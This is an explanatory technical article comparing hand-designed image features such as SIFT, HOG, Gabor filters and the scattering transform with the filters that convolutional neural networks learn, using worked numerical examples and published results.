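# Learned convolutional features compared with hand-engineered computer vision features

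## The designed pipeline and the learned network

Computer vision builds programs that extract information from images. One of its oldest problems is recognition, which means naming what a photograph shows. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) starts with the input to every such program, a grey image represented as a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). These numbers are a poor basis for recognition because two photographs of the same cup under different lamps may differ at almost every position in the grid. Recognition systems therefore first compute features, which are numbers that should change when the object changes but stay steady when only the lighting or the position does. They then classify the features.

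For decades, people specified how computer vision systems should compute features. Since about 2012, most systems have instead learned them from labelled photographs, using programs called convolutional neural networks. Some of the learned features, such as small filters for edges and stripes, look a lot like ones people had already designed. To find out how far the similarity goes, we need to describe both kinds of system in the same terms. Both begin with the same operation, which makes this easier.

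### Convolution

A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of weights. Convolving an image with it means laying the filter over one corner of the image, multiplying each weight by the number underneath, adding up the products and recording the sum, then sliding the filter along one step and repeating.

One row of pixels is enough to see it work. Take the filter (-1, 0, 1) and the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, which is dark on the left and lighter on the right. The filter fits in four places:

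- over 10, 10, 10 the sum is -10 + 0 + 10 = 0
- over 10, 10, 50 it is -10 + 0 + 50 = 40
- over 10, 50, 50 it is -10 + 0 + 50 = 40
- over 50, 50, 50 it is -50 + 0 + 50 = 0

The output is 0, 40, 40, 0: nothing where the row is flat, something where the brightness jumps. This filter is an edge detector, about the simplest there is. Adding 10 to every pixel would leave the output alone, since the weights sum to zero. Reversing the row, so that the light side comes first, would give 0, -40, -40, 0. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it, which here would only swap the signs. Neural-network software mostly skips the flip, and for a learned filter it makes no difference, because training can arrive at the flipped weights just as well.)

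On a real image the filter is two-dimensional, and rotating it by 90 degrees makes it respond to horizontal edges instead of vertical ones. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) points out that moving the object shifts the pattern of outputs by the same amount and, away from the borders, changes nothing else.

### What people designed

A typical recognition system of about 2005 to 2011 put an image through six stages.

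| Stage | What happens | Where the numbers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Small filters measure how brightness changes at each pixel | People wrote the weights |
| Bin by orientation | Each change goes into one of a few bins according to its direction | People chose the bins |
| Pool in cells | Within each small square of the image, the bins add up to a histogram | People chose the size and layout of the cells |
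| Normalise | Dividing by the overall strength of a group of cells cancels differences in contrast | People chose the formula |
| Encode | Many local descriptors become one long vector for the whole image | A clustering or mixture model, fitted to descriptors without labels |
| Classify | A classifier turns the vector into a score for each category | Fitted to labelled images |

Two famous designs, SIFT and HOG, cover the first four rows. SIFT, by Lowe, describes the patch around a point with a 4 by 4 grid of cells and eight orientations in each, which gives 128 numbers. HOG, which Dalal and Triggs introduced in 2005 to detect people, computes similar histograms densely over the image, and its output could go straight to a classifier without an encoding step. LeCun (2010) summarizes Dalal and Triggs's detector on a slide as edges, rectification, histograms and an SVM (a support vector machine,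 the standard classifier of the period). The first stage could also use other designed filters, such as the popular Gabor filter, a wave under a bell-shaped window that responds to stripes of one orientation and spacing.

For the encoding stage, Sivic and Zisserman proposed in 2003 to assign each descriptor to a "visual word" from a vocabulary and count how often each word occurs. In 2007, Perronnin and Dance proposed the Fisher vector, which describes the distribution of an image's descriptors in more detail.

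Competition entries combined several of these parts. The benchmark was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, with a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes the 2010 winner as using SIFT, a designed texture feature, two encodings and an SVM. The 2011 winner computed very long image vectors, compressed them and trained one linear SVM per category.

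*LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2014* (Goëau, Joly and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries to a contest in naming 500 plant species. One Hungarian team's entry shows which parts of such a system were fitted to data. The team computed SIFT descriptors all over each photograph, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to cut each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80. It fitted a mixture model with 256 components, turned each image into a Fisher vector, and trained an SVM on the result. The compression and the mixture model were fitted to data without species labels, which only the SVM used.

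The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* points out that the training loss (the measure of how wrong the system's answers are) updated the classifier but not the features. If SIFT discarded information that distinguishes two species of orchid, training on more labelled orchids could not recover it, and someone had to notice the problem and design a better feature.

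### What a network has in its place

A convolutional network uses much the same kinds of parts as SIFT and HOG. In 2010, LeCun and colleagues described both of these hand-engineered methods as a bank of filters, followed by a non-linear step and then pooling.

**Filters.** A convolutional layer applies many filters at once, and each of them reads every channel of its input. In LeCun and colleagues' notation, output channel j is

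y_j = b_j + Σ_i k_ij ∗ x_i

where x_i is the i-th input channel, k_ij is the grid of weights that joins it to output j, ∗ is convolution and b_j is a constant. For the first layer the input channels are the red, green and blue of the image. For the second layer they are the outputs of the first, so its filters combine edges rather than pixels, and so on up.

"Neuron" will mean one such output channel, which is one filter applied at every position. Publications define the word differently. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, counts every position separately and reports 650,000 neurons for its network. A series of articles in the online journal Distill analyzes a later network, InceptionV1, and counts channels, which gives around 10,000 neurons.

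The **rectified linear unit (ReLU)** computes max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. It leaves the output 0, 40, 40, 0 unchanged, but changes the reversed edge's output from 0, -40, -40, 0 to all zeros. After ReLU, this neuron detects only dark-to-light edges, so the network needs another neuron to detect light-to-dark edges.

A pooling layer replaces a neighbourhood of outputs with their maximum or average. If the outputs around an edge are 0, 40, 40, 0, their maximum is 40. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 40, 40, 0, 0, and the maximum is still 40. Pooling therefore makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards the edge's exact position.

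**Normalisation.** Doubling the contrast of the row, to 20, 20, 20, 100, 100, 100, doubles the outputs to 0, 80, 80, 0. Dividing either the original or the doubled outputs by the square root of their sum of squares gives 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0. Networks have used several versions of normalisation. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network divides each output by (2 + 0.0001 S) raised to the power 0.75, where S is the sum of squares over five neighbouring channels at the same position. Later networks replaced this with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by statistics taken over a batch of training images.

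**Backpropagation.** Training starts from random weights. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures its errors. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to calculate the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the cycle with the next batch.

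When the network trains on an image labeled "orchid", the label influences every layer, including the first-layer filters. The designed pipeline has no equivalent step. The network's first-layer filters are not programmed to find edges, and if they learn to, it is because detecting edges helped the network recognize orchids.

### The 2012 result

Convolutional networks were in use long before 2012. According to LeCun and colleagues, they were reading over 10% of all the cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. Their advantage on photographs was much less clear. The group's two-stage network scored 65.5% on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with 30 training images per category, which was level with a popular system built on SIFT.

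Krizhevsky and colleagues entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with the network now known as AlexNet. It has 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every output draws on every input. They trained it on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two graphics processors. The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with designed features, from a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors.

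AlexNet's 16.4% comes from averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own data. Many accounts, including Dive into Deep Learning, give 15.3%, which comes from averaging seven networks, two of them first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of some 15 million images. The 16.4% is the fairer comparison because it involved no extra data, and the Tokyo team also averaged several classifiers. A single AlexNet network had 18.2% on the validation images.

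The gap is large compared with the improvement in earlier years. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and the best entry using designed features in 2012 did no better than that. The categories changed a little between years, so small differences in error are unreliable, but designed features seem to have been approaching their limit. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and in 2014 GoogLeNet, the contest name for InceptionV1, won with an error of 6.7%.

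AlexNet differed from the Tokyo entry in nearly every respect, including its depth, the amount of computation, the cropped and mirrored copies of the training images, and dropout, which switches off half the units of certain layers at random during training. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the value of learned filters over designed ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured a 1.2-point reduction in top-5 error from normalisation and a 0.3-point reduction from overlapping the pooling windows. The contest showed that a system trained end to end beat systems that were mostly designed, but not which designed stages had limited their accuracy, or whether the network had replaced each stage with something different or rediscovered it.

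### Four meanings of "reproduce"

The claim that a network reproduces a designed stage can mean that it has the same weights as that stage, gives the same responses to the same stimuli, keeps the same information about the image, or plays the same role in the system. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Some can be true while others are false, and each requires a different kind of test.

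The first layer's **weights** multiply pixels, so each filter can be printed as a small picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues did this for AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters and saw filters tuned to a variety of orientations and frequencies, along with coloured blobs. A stricter test than visual inspection is to fit the designer's formula to the learned weights and measure how much it leaves unexplained. Deeper in the network, the weights multiply the outputs of other neurons and mean little until one knows what those neurons do. One paper in the Distill series works out an algorithm from a trained network's deeper weights, then builds a network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. This makes the interpretation of the weights testable, because the hand-built network could fail to behave like the trained one.

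Different weights can still give the same **responses**. If an absolute value is taken after filtering, (1, 0, -1) and (-1, 0, 1) give identical outputs on every image. Matching responses can be tested by showing both systems the same stimuli, such as edges at every angle, and comparing the outputs, but a test that uses only sharp edges can miss a difference. For example, on the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the edge detector (1, 0, -1) and the filter (-1, 2, -1), each followed by an absolute value, both give 0, 40, 40, 0. On a steady ramp of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, the edge detector gives 20 at every position, while the other filter gives 0.

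Whether a system keeps the same **information** is a question about what one could still work out from its output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, test this by inversion. They compute the features of a photograph, put the photograph aside, start from random noise, and adjust the noise until its features match. Whatever the features failed to record, the reconstruction is free to get wrong. In symbols, they look for the image x that minimises

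ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) + λR(x)

where Φ(x) stands for the features of x, Φ₀ for the features of the original photograph, ℓ for the distance between the two, and R for a penalty on images that don't look natural, with λ setting its weight. The penalty needs watching, since some of what looks right in a reconstruction may come from R and not from the features. And the test is deliberately blind to form. Flip the sign of every feature and all the responses change, while the information stays exactly as it was. Mahendran and Vedaldi draw this line themselves: earlier work had looked at how a network arrives at its outputs, and they ask what those outputs preserve.

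A stage's **role** is what it contributes to the rest of the system, which can be tested by removing or replacing the stage and measuring the accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers lowers top-1 performance, where only the single best guess counts, by about 2%. A small loss is hard to interpret because the remaining layers, if trained afresh, may learn to do what the missing layer did. Swapping parts between the two kinds of system also tests role. In the plant contest that Goëau and colleagues describe, an Australian team fed the outputs of two layers of a network already trained on ImageNet to a separate classifier, just as others did with their encoded SIFT features. The learned layers could therefore be used in place of designed features, but this doesn't show whether they computed anything resembling SIFT.

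## Gabor filters and the filters of the first layer

Many of the filters that networks learn in their first layer look like Gabor filters. How closely they match and what the match proves both depend on the Gabor formula and on how researchers fit it to the learned weights.

### The formula

Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, give the full two-dimensional formula for a Gabor filter, which in terms of wavelength is

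g(x, y) = A exp(−x′²/(2σ_x²) − y′²/(2σ_y²)) cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ
y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The exponential is the bell-shaped window and the cosine is the wave. Eight numbers fix the filter:

- θ sets the orientation. The wave runs in the x′ direction, so its stripes lie at right angles to that.
- λ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next.
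- φ, the phase, slides the wave along under the window.
- σ_x and σ_y set how far the window extends across the stripes and along them.
- x₀ and y₀ place the centre, and A sets the overall strength.

A one-dimensional slice shows what the weights look like. With a wavelength of 4, a window width σ of 2 and a phase of 0, the weights at positions −3 to 3 are

0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0

At position 2, for instance, the window has fallen to exp(−4/8) = 0.61 and the wave is at its trough, −1.

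This filter prefers stripes of its own wavelength. On the row 30, 10, 30, 50, 30, 10, 30, which has a light stripe in the middle, it gives about 38. A flat row of 30s gives about −6, so the stripes add 44. Stripes of equal contrast but half the wavelength, 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, change the output by only about 4. Engineers call such a filter bandpass, since it passes a band of wavelengths and suppresses coarser and finer patterns. (The −6 on a flat row arises because the weights don't quite sum to zero. Subtracting their mean would remove it.)

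Shifting the phase by a quarter of a cycle gives the weights 0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32. The middle three are the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) from the previous section, scaled by 0.88. The same formula therefore produces either a stripe detector or an edge detector, depending on the phase.

Designers had several reasons to use Gabor filters. A narrow window locates a pattern precisely but leaves its wavelength vague, a wide window does the reverse, and the filter's Gaussian window gives the best possible compromise. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sarwar, Panda and Roy, 2017) adds that Gabor filters distinguish textures well and model the simple cells of the mammalian visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars of one orientation.

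In practice, a designer uses a bank of Gabor filters. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, give a standard rule for the frequencies, ω_n = (π/2)(√2)^−(n−1), which gives wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 pixels and so on. A designer who follows this rule chooses every wavelength before looking at any images.

### What first layers contain

The filters in AlexNet's first layer are 11 by 11 pixels and span three colour channels. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) compares the blobs, edges and bars among them with a filter bank that Leung and Malik designed for computer vision, which has counterparts even for the blobs.

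"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports that Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors are the two main kinds of feature in the first layer of every vision network examined. A colour-contrast detector adds up one colour and subtracts another. If it adds red and subtracts green, a grey pixel with red, green and blue all at 50 gives 0, and a reddish pixel with red 80, green 20 and blue 50 gives 60. Averaging the three colours turns both pixels into the same grey, 50, so a Gabor bank that reads greyscale images cannot distinguish them, however many orientations it has.

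The learned Gabor filters also tend to come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. After ReLU, one filter responds to an edge when one side is dark, and the other responds when the opposite side is dark. The next layer can combine them into a complex Gabor neuron, which responds in both cases. A designer who takes the absolute value of a filter's output needs only one filter from each pair.

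The first layer of InceptionV1 has the usual two kinds of feature, but they are messier than in other networks, with imperfect stripes and impure colour contrasts. The researchers thought it likely that little of the training signal had reached the earliest layers, but said they had no way of knowing. The network predates batch normalisation and Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, and both make deep networks much easier to train. If the researchers are right, the messiness comes from the training and is little evidence of which filters would suit the task.

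Neurons can respond in an orderly way even when their weights look untidy. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes an automatic method that searches for the stimulus attributes, such as orientation, that account for most of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. The paper reports that the method finds the correct attributes both for an artificial Gabor bank, where the answer is already known, and for the first two layers of InceptionV1.

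### How closely the formula fits

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to the learned filters of a network trained to classify small greyscale photographs into ten categories. The network's main filtering layer had 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and their mean correlation with the fitted Gabor functions was 92.61%.

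That average covers only the 48 filters that fitted best. Some of the others had more complicated shapes, neither Gabor-like nor blob-like. The journal version of *Emergence of Lie Symmetries* gives a mean correlation of 89.14%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation the fit explains, so the two averages leave very roughly 14% and 20% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The fit is good, but the filters differ from Gabor functions by more than a little noise.

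Bertoni and colleagues also added an extra layer at the front of the network, with a single 11 by 11 filter, to imitate the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. The network learned a round filter there, with a 93.67% correlation with the Laplacian of Gaussian, a classic designed filter that compares a spot with its surroundings. Without the extra layer, both blobs and Gabor-like filters appeared in the first layer, much as they do in AlexNet. The reported fit therefore comes from a network whose extra layer had separated the blobs from the Gabor-like filters.

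This test also leaves out colour, because the photographs were grey. A filter can have a high correlation without having stripes, because when the wavelength is very long compared with the window, the cosine barely changes across the filter and the formula reduces to a plain Gaussian blob. The neuroscientist Ringach used the ratios σ_x/λ and σ_y/λ to distinguish blobs from stripes when he measured cells in monkeys, and Bertoni and colleagues applied them to the learned filters in their 2019 network. In the worked example above, σ/λ is 0.5, which is large enough for the stripes to show.

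### Similar filters without labels

A natural explanation for edge filters in a trained network is that they help it classify objects. If that were the only reason they form, they should not appear without a classification task.

Olshausen and Field found in 1996 that they do. They looked for a set of small pictures from which one could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few pictures for each patch. In symbols, they minimised

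Σ (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + β Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch I as a sum of the pictures φ_i, each multiplied by its amount a_i. The second term, weighted by β, penalises using many pictures at once. This method is called sparse coding, and it uses no labels. The learned pictures were localised, oriented and bandpass, like Gabor filters and the receptive fields of simple cells.

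Another objective that uses no labels gives similar results. *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* fits Gabor functions to the weights of 400 units trained on image patches, and reports a squared error under 10% of the summed squared weights for 398 of them. These units appear closer to Gabor functions than the filters of Bertoni and colleagues' network, which was trained with labels. The comparison is loose, because the patches and the measures differ and this fit had an extra constant to adjust, but it does not support the idea that filters become Gabor-like because of labels.

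These results suggest that the filters' shape comes from the photographs. Natural images are full of contours, and a filter shaped like a piece of contour describes a patch compactly. In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, Loxley (2013) took the Gabor shape as given and learned only the distribution of its parameters. Size, wavelength and the proportions of the window were strongly correlated, and a few values were far larger than the rest. A filter bank with parameters drawn from these distributions reconstructed images much better than one with uniformly sampled parameters. Learning could therefore improve on a designer's evenly spaced bank even if every learned filter were a perfect Gabor function.

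Sparse coding and a convolutional first layer learn similar-looking patterns but use them differently. In sparse coding, the patterns φ_i are added together to reconstruct a patch, and finding their weights a_i requires solving an optimisation problem for each patch. A convolutional layer takes a single weighted sum at each position. Olshausen and Field's result shows that the statistics of photographs favour such patterns under a sparsity objective, but it does not show that a classifier learns them for the same reason.

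### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, attribute these filters to the networks' architecture. Their argument starts from the fact that convolving a wave with any filter gives a wave of the same wavelength, though its height and position may change. Applying (−1, 0, 1) to the row 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 gives −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, which has the same wavelength of 4 and twice the height. Most other patterns change shape. Mathematicians call the waves eigenfunctions of convolution.

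A pure wave extends forever, whereas a convolutional layer works on small neighbourhoods. Multiplying the wave by a window makes it local, and if the window is Gaussian, the result is a Gabor filter. Hadji and Wildes conclude that a network trying to represent its input locally will learn such filters, whatever images it trains on. They cite a 1986 result by Linsker, in which training on random noise produced oriented filters, as evidence that contours in natural images cannot be the only cause of these filters.

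This property of waves is a weak explanation for the learned weights, though, because waves keep their shape under convolution with any weights, including the random ones a network starts with. The property makes waves convenient for describing what a filter does, but it doesn't mean that training must turn the filter itself into a wave. The models in the last few paragraphs that were trained without labels also learned Gabor-like patterns from separate patches, without sliding a filter over an image.

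If the argument is right, oriented bandpass filters should appear in every layer. Hadji and Wildes tested this by fitting a Gabor-like function to each filter of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, varying the function's frequency, direction and window width, and recording the root-mean-square error. The median error was under 0.04 in AlexNet's first layer and under 0.02 in all later layers. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to an ideal filter produced an error of 0.04.

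The errors are lower in deep layers, but deep filters also usually have small weights, since each neuron adds up contributions from many channels. If every weight in a filter lay within 0.02 of zero, a filter of zeros would fit it with an error no greater than 0.02. Hadji and Wildes do not mention rescaling the filters before fitting, so their errors cannot show that deep filters match the formula better than shallow ones. A correlation or a percentage of variation explained would have been easier to interpret. They do print typical AlexNet filters beside the fits, and those filters show oriented structure.

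They also test each small grid of weights separately. A deep neuron combines many such grids, one for each input channel, and what it responds to depends on the combination. A curve detector could therefore contain an oriented grid without being a Gabor filter.

### Training on random labels

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested the role of the labels directly. They first needed a way to compare two first layers whose filters come in a different order or number. Their method uses principal component analysis to turn the patches of the training images into a list of basic patterns, which for photographs run from coarse to fine. Then it measures how strongly the whole set of filters responds to each pattern:

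e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

Here w_k is the k-th of K filters, u_i is the i-th pattern, and w_k · u_i is their dot product. The list of values e_i is the layer's energy profile.

Trained networks had very similar profiles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, networks with the same design but different random starting weights had profiles with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between two different designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, was 0.87. The trained networks' profiles peaked at intermediate frequencies and had almost no correlation with those of the untrained filters.

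Chowers and Weiss then trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, so no feature can help it recognise a category. The first-layer profiles correlated with those from true labels at 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on the related CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on a set of celebrity faces. In another experiment, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest. Deep networks performed almost as well as before because the later layers learned to compensate, which shows that they do not need the usual first-layer profile to classify well.

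Their explanation comes from a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, no ReLU and a squared-error loss. For this case they derived a formula. Apart from a constant factor and a small remainder from the starting weights, it is

e_i = [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i

where λ_i is now the strength of pattern i in the training patches (no longer a wavelength), η is the size of the training steps and t is their number. The labels do not appear in it.

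An example with three patterns shows how it behaves. The coarse, medium and fine patterns have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and η is 0.1.

| Training steps | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 10 | 100 |

At first the filters pick up mostly the coarse pattern, which dominates the images. After 1,000 steps they pick up the medium pattern most strongly, as in real networks. With unlimited training, the filters would amplify each pattern in inverse proportion to its strength. This operation is called whitening, and it removes the correlation between neighbouring positions. Training stops long before that point, so the whitening is only partial.

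The profiles predicted by the formula correlate with those of real networks at 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for the faces, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t to give the best match. The formula assumes that labels are uncorrelated with the individual patterns, and Chowers and Weiss measured correlations near zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet categories. When they built artificial categories that depended on one pattern, the profiles for true and random labels no longer agreed, as the theory predicts.

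The formula does not determine the shape of the filters. Adding a filter with vertical stripes to one with horizontal stripes gives a plaid pattern, and subtracting one from the other gives a second plaid. After division by √2, the two plaid filters have exactly the same energy profile as the two striped ones. Since the profile records which frequencies a layer passes, a layer of plaids could match a layer of Gabor filters perfectly. Sparse coding distinguishes between them, because a plaid filter would respond to patches of either orientation and so be active more often. Chowers and Weiss explain a good deal about the frequencies in a first layer without labels, but not why a classifier learns stripes rather than plaids.

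### Filters of 3 by 3 pixels

VGG16 and many other networks use first-layer filters only 3 pixels wide, which is almost too small for a useful comparison with Gabor filters. Cutting the worked example to its three middle weights leaves 0, 1, 0, which copies the pixel. The phase-shifted version becomes −0.88, 0, 0.88, an ordinary edge detector. A wavelength of 4 pixels no longer fits in the window, so the filter loses the selectivity that designers wanted from a Gabor function.

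Fitting the Gabor function doesn't help much either. On a single colour channel, the full function has eight adjustable numbers and a 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, so a close fit would be weak evidence that the filter is Gabor-like. On a 7 by 7 filter, the same eight numbers must fit 49 weights. *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, which compares filters learned without labels with measured cells, discards any filter whose window is under 0.3 pixels wide because the fits are imprecise. Hadji and Wildes examined three networks and found the largest first-layer errors in VGG16, which has the smallest first-layer filters. They suggest filter size as a possible reason.

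Such a network can still build larger stripe detectors across several layers. A 3 by 3 filter that reads the outputs of another 3 by 3 layer covers 5 by 5 pixels of the image, and a third layer extends this to 7 by 7. These detectors would not appear in the first layer's weights, but showing the network stripes of different orientations and wavelengths could reveal them. The energy profile can still be used, since it makes no assumption about the filters' shape. It has 27 components for 3 by 3 filters over three colours, the size used in most of Chowers and Weiss's experiments.

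Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have added few new fits for image classifiers. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* applies a broader version of the test to networks trained to predict the responses of biological neurons. It fits a Gaussian, a difference of two Gaussians and a Gabor function to each colour channel of 48 first-layer filters of 9 by 9 pixels, and keeps the highest share of variation explained. Using three functions allows blobs and centre-surround filters to match a known shape too. However, the best score only measures whether a filter resembles any of the three, so a layer full of blobs could score as well as a layer full of Gabor filters.

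## Can fixed filters replace the learned ones?

A network may learn Gabor-like filters without needing them. Researchers can test this by putting designed filters into a network, holding them fixed, training the remaining layers, and comparing the accuracy with that of a fully learned network.

A network's good score with fixed Gabor filters doesn't by itself show that the filters' design helped, because fixed noise might do equally well. When Chowers and Weiss froze first layers at random weights, deep networks did almost as well as before. Testing whether the design helps therefore requires a random baseline as well as a learned one.

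### The scattering transform

Mallat introduced the scattering transform, a convolutional network that uses only designed filters and needs no training. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko et al., 2018) describes how the transform filters the image, takes the absolute value and averages, then repeats the process to recover some of the information lost in averaging.

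The filters are Morlet wavelets, which are essentially Gabor filters with weights that sum to zero. They come in pairs, with the two filters in each pair a quarter of a cycle apart. A rough one-dimensional pair for a wavelength of 4 pixels is (−0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.25) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5). On a row of stripes that repeats 1, 0, −1, 0, the five-weight filter gives 1, 0, −1, 0 and the three-weight filter gives 0, −1, 0, 1.

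The next step combines the two outputs a and b at each position into √(a² + b²), the absolute value of a complex number with those two parts. In this example, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. If the stripes move by one pixel, a and b both change, but the result is still 1 everywhere. It measures how strong the stripes are and doesn't depend on exactly where the light ones fall.

The transform then averages these strengths over a Gaussian window about 2^J pixels wide and keeps one value for every 2^J pixels in each direction. It has to take the absolute value before averaging, because filter responses such as 1, 0, −1, 0 would otherwise average to zero however strong the contrast.

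Averaging loses the arrangement of the stripes. A row with stripes only on its left half can give strengths of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, while a row with fainter stripes all the way along can give eight strengths of 0.5. Both average 0.5. The transform therefore applies coarser wavelets to the unaveraged strengths, takes absolute values again and averages the result. Even the small filter (−0.5, 0, 0.5) distinguishes the two rows, because it gives zero everywhere on the constant strengths and −0.5 at two positions where the stripes stop.

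In symbols, the three sets of outputs are

S⁰ = x ∗ φ
S¹ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ
S² = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

where x is the image, φ is the averaging window, ψ₁ runs over every scale and orientation, and ψ₂ runs over the coarser scales. With J = 4 and eight orientations, there are 1 + 32 + 384 = 417 numbers per colour, or 1,251 in all, at each of 14 by 14 positions in a 224-pixel image.

A third round would add little. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), Bruna and Mallat measured how much of the signal's energy (its sum of squares) each round captures on Caltech-101. With J = 4, S⁰ captures 61.5%, S¹ 33.9%, S² 4.1% and a third round only 0.16%.

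### Hybrid networks on ImageNet

On its own, the scattering transform does badly on ImageNet. Oyallon and colleagues put a linear classifier on top and got 17.4% top-1 accuracy, compared with 12.9% for a similar network of random filters and about 57% for AlexNet. Earlier results on smaller datasets had looked more promising. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that two scattering layers gave similar accuracy on the Caltech databases to a two-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

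The hybrids add learned layers on top of the fixed filters. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) introduced two, and the longer 2018 paper gives the details. One adds three layers of 1 by 1 convolutions, followed by fully connected layers. A 1 by 1 filter takes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position, so it can't detect any new spatial arrangement. The other adds a ten-layer ResNet, a type of network with shortcuts that carry each block's input around the block. Its baseline is an ordinary ResNet-18.

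In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) reduced the learned layers to something they could analyse, to find out what those layers contribute. The accuracies below are percentages on ImageNet's validation images.

| Network | Source | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering + three 1 by 1 layers | Oyallon and colleagues | 57.0 | 79.6 |
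| AlexNet | Oyallon and colleagues | 56.9 | 80.1 |
| Scattering + ResNet-10 | Oyallon and colleagues | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Oyallon and colleagues | 68.9 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-200 | Oyallon and colleagues | 78.3 | 94.2 |
| Scattering + classifier with two hidden layers | Zarka and colleagues | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| The same with a learned dictionary | Zarka and colleagues | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| AlexNet | Zarka and colleagues | 56.5 | 79.1 |

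The ResNet pair is the best-controlled comparison because both networks had the same training procedure and similar numbers of parameters (12.8 million for the hybrid and 11.7 million for ResNet-18). Their accuracies differed by 0.2 points, so on ImageNet a network of this size loses almost no accuracy when designed filters replace its early layers. However, the hybrid still has ten learned layers that could compensate for poor early features. Oyallon and colleagues did not train the same ResNet-10 on random features, which would have tested this.

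The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10. A hybrid network reached 93.1%, compared with 95.7% for a learned network of a similar type, although the training settings had been tuned for learned networks. With only 100 training images, the hybrid was more accurate, at 38.9% compared with 34.7%. Four years later, *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still described a significant gap between hybrid and fully trained networks.

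Oyallon and colleagues also tried the reverse substitution. They trained a hybrid to 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze its upper layers, and trained a five-layer convolutional network to replace the scattering transform. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than the original hybrid's, so learned filters could provide usable input to layers trained on scattering features. Because the replacement was trained to classify rather than to copy the transform's outputs, it may compute something quite different.

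Zarka and colleagues' learned part is a dictionary, a matrix D with 2,048 columns, each of which is a pattern of scattering values. At each position, the network looks for amounts α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α_m, with every α_m ≥ 0

where β is the scattering vector after compression to 256 numbers. This is the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photographs, except that D is trained here to reduce classification errors. Twelve layers with shared weights do the search. Each layer compares Dα with β, corrects α, subtracts a threshold and applies ReLU, which sets small amounts to zero. In the end only about 4% of the amounts are non-zero.

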